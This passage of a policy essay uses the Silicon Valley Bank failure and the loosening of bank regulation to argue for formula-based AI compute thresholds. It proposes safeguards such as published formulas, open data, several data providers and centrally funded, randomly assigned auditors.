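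Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, had asked the Senate in 2015 to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed no systemic risk. The bank had about $40 billion in assets then and about $210 billion by the end of 2022, still below the new threshold. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect all of the bank's depositors, including those with balances above the insurance limit.

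Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published the *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* that April. Barr blamed the bank's managers for failing to control its risks, and the Fed's supervisors for recognising the problems late and not forcing the bank to fix them. The review also concluded that the lighter rules and a shift toward less assertive supervision had made oversight less effective. It estimated that under the earlier rules, the bank would have been about 9 percent short of the liquid assets it needed in December 2022. Barr conceded that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure.

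Critics disputed the review's findings about the 2019 rules. Michelle Bowman, another Fed board member, objected that a single board member had overseen the review and called for an independent one. Randal Quarles, who led supervision when the Fed wrote the rules, denied that they had caused the failure. Other critics pointed out that the Fed's 2022 stress test assumed falling interest rates, whereas Silicon Valley Bank lost money because rates rose. More frequent testing might therefore have missed the problem. The critics have a good case that supervisors already had enough information and power to act, but they don't account for the estimated shortage of liquid assets, which the earlier rules would have revealed.

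The 2018 change also meets only part of the test for capture. Banks sought it and benefited from it, but people with other reasons supported it too. Barney Frank, for whom the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act is partly named, thought the $50 billion threshold was too low. He later joined the board of Signature Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, but says he held that opinion before he joined.

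Consumer prices rose about 15 percent between 2010 and 2018, so a formula indexed to inflation would have raised the threshold from $50 billion to about $58 billion. Congress would have had to defend the other $192 billion of the increase to $250 billion as what it was, a judgement that the original threshold had been far too low.

The precedent is also relevant to the EU's power to designate AI models below its compute threshold. The Fed kept a similar power over banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets, and used it to relax the rules. Such a power gives little protection if the official who holds it shares the views of the people who raised the threshold.

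### Safeguards

A published formula gives everyone a baseline for judging the regulator's threshold. If the formula gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP and the regulator chooses 10^26, anyone can list the models in between and check who makes them. Regulators can still depart from the formula, as bank regulators did with their capital buffers, but the public can see when they do.

Written reasons help only if the law specifies what they must contain. The President's reports on computer export limits met a legal duty for years while leaving out much of what Congress had asked for. An AI law could require the regulator to state the formula's result, the new evidence, the models that the change adds or removes, and every company that asked for the change. If any of these were missing, the formula's number would apply. Companies could still lobby through trade associations, so the regulator should also have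 to name the members that paid for the lobbying.

Open data lets outsiders recalculate the result. Developers may object that exact compute figures would help their competitors, but a regulator could instead publish the number of models in each range. An entry such as "14 models between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP" would reveal little about any one company but still show how many models a higher threshold would exempt.

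Using several data providers protects against one that is careless or dependent on a developer. Suppose three of them estimate the largest training run at 4, 5 and 12 × 10^26 FLOP. The average is 7 and the median is 5. If the highest estimate rises to 21, the average rises to 10 but the median stays at 5. This protection works only if the providers do their own research, because estimates that all start from Epoch's database are likely to share its errors.

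The leaked Anthropic draft would have let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This would have stopped developers from paying directly for a favourable result, but an evaluator who wanted another contract would still have had a reason to be lenient. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, would require auditors to hold a licence. The government could then remove a bad auditor, but an auditor's income could still depend on pleasing the client.

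An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a stronger remedy (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*). The state required polluting factories to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made all these changes together, the experiment can't show how much the central funding contributed.

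AI regulators could easily copy the central fund by charging every covered developer a fee. Random assignment would be harder for now, because there may be only two or three suitable auditors to choose from. Repeated checks are still feasible, because a second auditor can redo a small part of the first one's work.

### Does a formula only move the politics earlier?

Setting the threshold by formula doesn't remove politics from it, because somebody has to choose the formula, and companies will lobby over that choice too. For example, the threshold could be one tenth or one thirtieth of the compute used in the largest training run, and the difference could decide whether a dozen developers need an audit.

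A company lobbying for a higher threshold this year knows exactly which of its models will fall below it, while one lobbying over a formula that will run until 2032 has to guess how it and its rivals will train models by then. Because its interest is less certain, it has more reason to accept a rule that would be fair whoever is ahead, though this advantage is smaller for a developer with firm long-term plans. A formula also makes it harder to keep an old threshold through delay. A fixed number stays in place whenever the legislature does nothing, as in California, but a company that wants to stop a formula from changing the threshold has to persuade someone to intervene.

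The greater danger is that the largest developers will write the formula because nobody else has prepared one. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, wants AI regulation, but not designed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal law gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on threshold definitions, measurement methods or the institutions that would do the assessing. Whoever fills in those details later will make many of the important decisions.

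Legislators can reduce the risk of political influence over a threshold formula by testing it before they adopt it. They could publish the thresholds that the formula and its main alternatives would have set in each of the past five years, along with the companies each would have covered. Rival companies will notice if the proposed formula leaves out a developer that all the alternatives would cover.
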